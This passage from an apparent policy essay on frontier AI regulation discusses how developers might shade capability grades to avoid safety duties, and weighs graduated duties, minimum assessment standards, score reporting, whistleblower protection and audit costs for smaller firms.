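Reports can also leak trade secrets or explain how to repeat an attack. Arnold and Llerena want clear confidentiality rules, but they value public scrutiny and note that outside experts helped explain the Hugging Face break-in. They criticise state laws that limit officials' ability to share developers' assessments of internal use, because the federal government might need that information. A regulator could quickly announce that an incident had happened and withhold the technical details until the affected companies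 had fixed the flaw.

### Duties that rise in smaller steps

Splitting a large duty into several smaller ones reduces the gain from staying below any single line. In the original example, one false grade saved the developer $10 million for an expected loss of $6 million (a 0.2 chance of losing $30 million). A regulator could instead require $2 million of safeguards at each of five scores between 50 and 70. Lowering a score slightly to avoid one of these requirements would then save only $2 million, less than the expected loss. Even if the loss after detection fell to $12 million because the lie was smaller, the expected loss would be $2.4 million, still more than the saving.

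Tax records give some support to the idea that small steps reduce bunching. Saez found few signs of bunching where American tax rates rose gradually, although people's imperfect control over their income may also explain that. But Delhi increased the number of required VAT returns in three steps, and firms still bunched below all three.

Some AI safeguards are easy to strengthen in steps. A developer can give a new model to 100 testers, then to 10,000 customers, and increase monitoring as access grows. This is harder with security for a model's weights, because a thief needs only one way in. A schedule with many steps is also harder for small companies to follow and for outsiders to check.

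### Why would a developer test its model?

If a duty begins only when a developer assesses a model and finds a danger, the developer can avoid the duty by not assessing the model. Arnold and Llerena raise this problem for reporting rules that depend on a risk assessment. If the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a developer has a reason to skip it or do it badly.

Suppose a thorough test costs $1 million and has a 30 percent chance of revealing an ability that requires $10 million of safeguards. The cost of testing is then $1 million plus 0.3 × $10 million, or $4 million on average. Whether this is worth paying depends on how the rules treat an untested model:

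| Untested models count as | Expected cost of testing | Cost of not testing |
|---|---|---|
| Below the line | $4 million | $0 |
| Above the line | $4 million | $10 million |

Precautionary classification therefore gives the developer a reason to test, but also a reason to run a weak test that finds nothing and then claim that the model is safe. Arnold and Llerena propose addressing the wider problem by requiring a minimum assessment. For capability tests, the minimum could specify which dangers to test for, how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities, and when to repeat the tests.

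A fixed list of tests would soon be out of date, and developers might do only what it required. Regulators therefore need the power to update the list, and outside evaluators need some freedom to choose their own tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors set their own measures instead of only confirming those the company chose. They also want reviews after major changes, because an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer updates its model.

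Arnold and Llerena cite METR and other evaluation groups, which argue for periodic reports. If developers must finish an assessment before each release, they have a reason to rush it. A report every few months separates the assessment from the launch date and can cover models that a company uses only in-house. But a periodic report could come too late to prevent a dangerous release, so urgent incidents and major launches would still need their own deadlines.

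Precaution would also put expensive safeguards on some harmless models. In the example, if every developer skipped the test and accepted the higher grade, seven in ten would pay $10 million for safeguards their models didn't need. A developer could challenge a high grade by paying for a better test, and a regulator could let the developer remove the safeguards if an outside evaluator agreed with the result.

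### Reporting the score as well as the grade

A developer that reports only "below High" doesn't tell outsiders how close its model came to the line. If it also reports the score, the margin of error and the score that would have triggered a higher grade, outsiders can see which decisions were close. For example, outsiders could see from OpenAI's published scores that GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex were only about three successful attempts apart on one test, although OpenAI graded them differently. A regulator that collected scores for several years could also look for clusters just below the line, if developers used the same tests.

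Reported numbers still need to be checked. The auditors in Gujarat reported exact pollution readings, many of them false. But the problem was visible because so many readings were just below the limit. That cluster would not have appeared if the auditors had reported only "compliant" or "not compliant".

Detailed results can be dangerous to publish. If a developer published how well its model performs each step in making a pathogen, criminals could learn which steps it would help them with. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving the full audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. Auditors could also read the most sensitive material at the developer's offices under a confidentiality agreement. These arrangements cost more than publishing a table, and they require the public to trust the people who see the full results.

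### Protecting staff who disagree

Employees often know about a doubtful grade long before an outsider could find out. Suppose that 20 people know a developer shaded a grade, and that each has an independent 2 percent chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33

That is about the chance of detection at which honesty became the cheaper choice in the original example. If better protection raised each person's chance of speaking up to 5 percent, the overall chance of detection would be about 64 percent. If the law protected only five of the 20 and the others stayed silent, it would fall to about 23 percent. These figures are only a guide, because real employees influence one another, but they show that the number of people the law covers matters.

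SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the bill had wanted. An engineer who noticed a problem while doing other work might therefore have less protection than safety staff.

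A developer could also ask everyone who assessed a model to record their own grade before seeing the final one, and keep those records for auditors. If staff repeatedly recommended a higher grade than the executives chose, an auditor would know which decisions to examine. Staff can be wrong, and a disgruntled employee could use a safety complaint as a pretext to reveal secrets. A confidential channel to a regulator with technical experts would reduce that risk, and the employee wouldn't have to persuade a manager first.

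### Smaller developers

Audits and minimum tests cost relatively more for smaller companies. A $1 million audit would be 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 2 percent for one earning $50 million. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as SB 53 does for its safety-framework duties, but the exemption creates another line that a growing company may want to stay below. The Carnegie report lists which companies to cover among the choices California still has to make.

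Brundage and colleagues would instead vary the depth of the audit. They recommend their lowest level of assurance for frontier AI in general and the next level for the developers closest to the state of the art. This would reduce the cost for smaller developers, but someone, preferably not the developers, would have to decide which developers are in the leading group.
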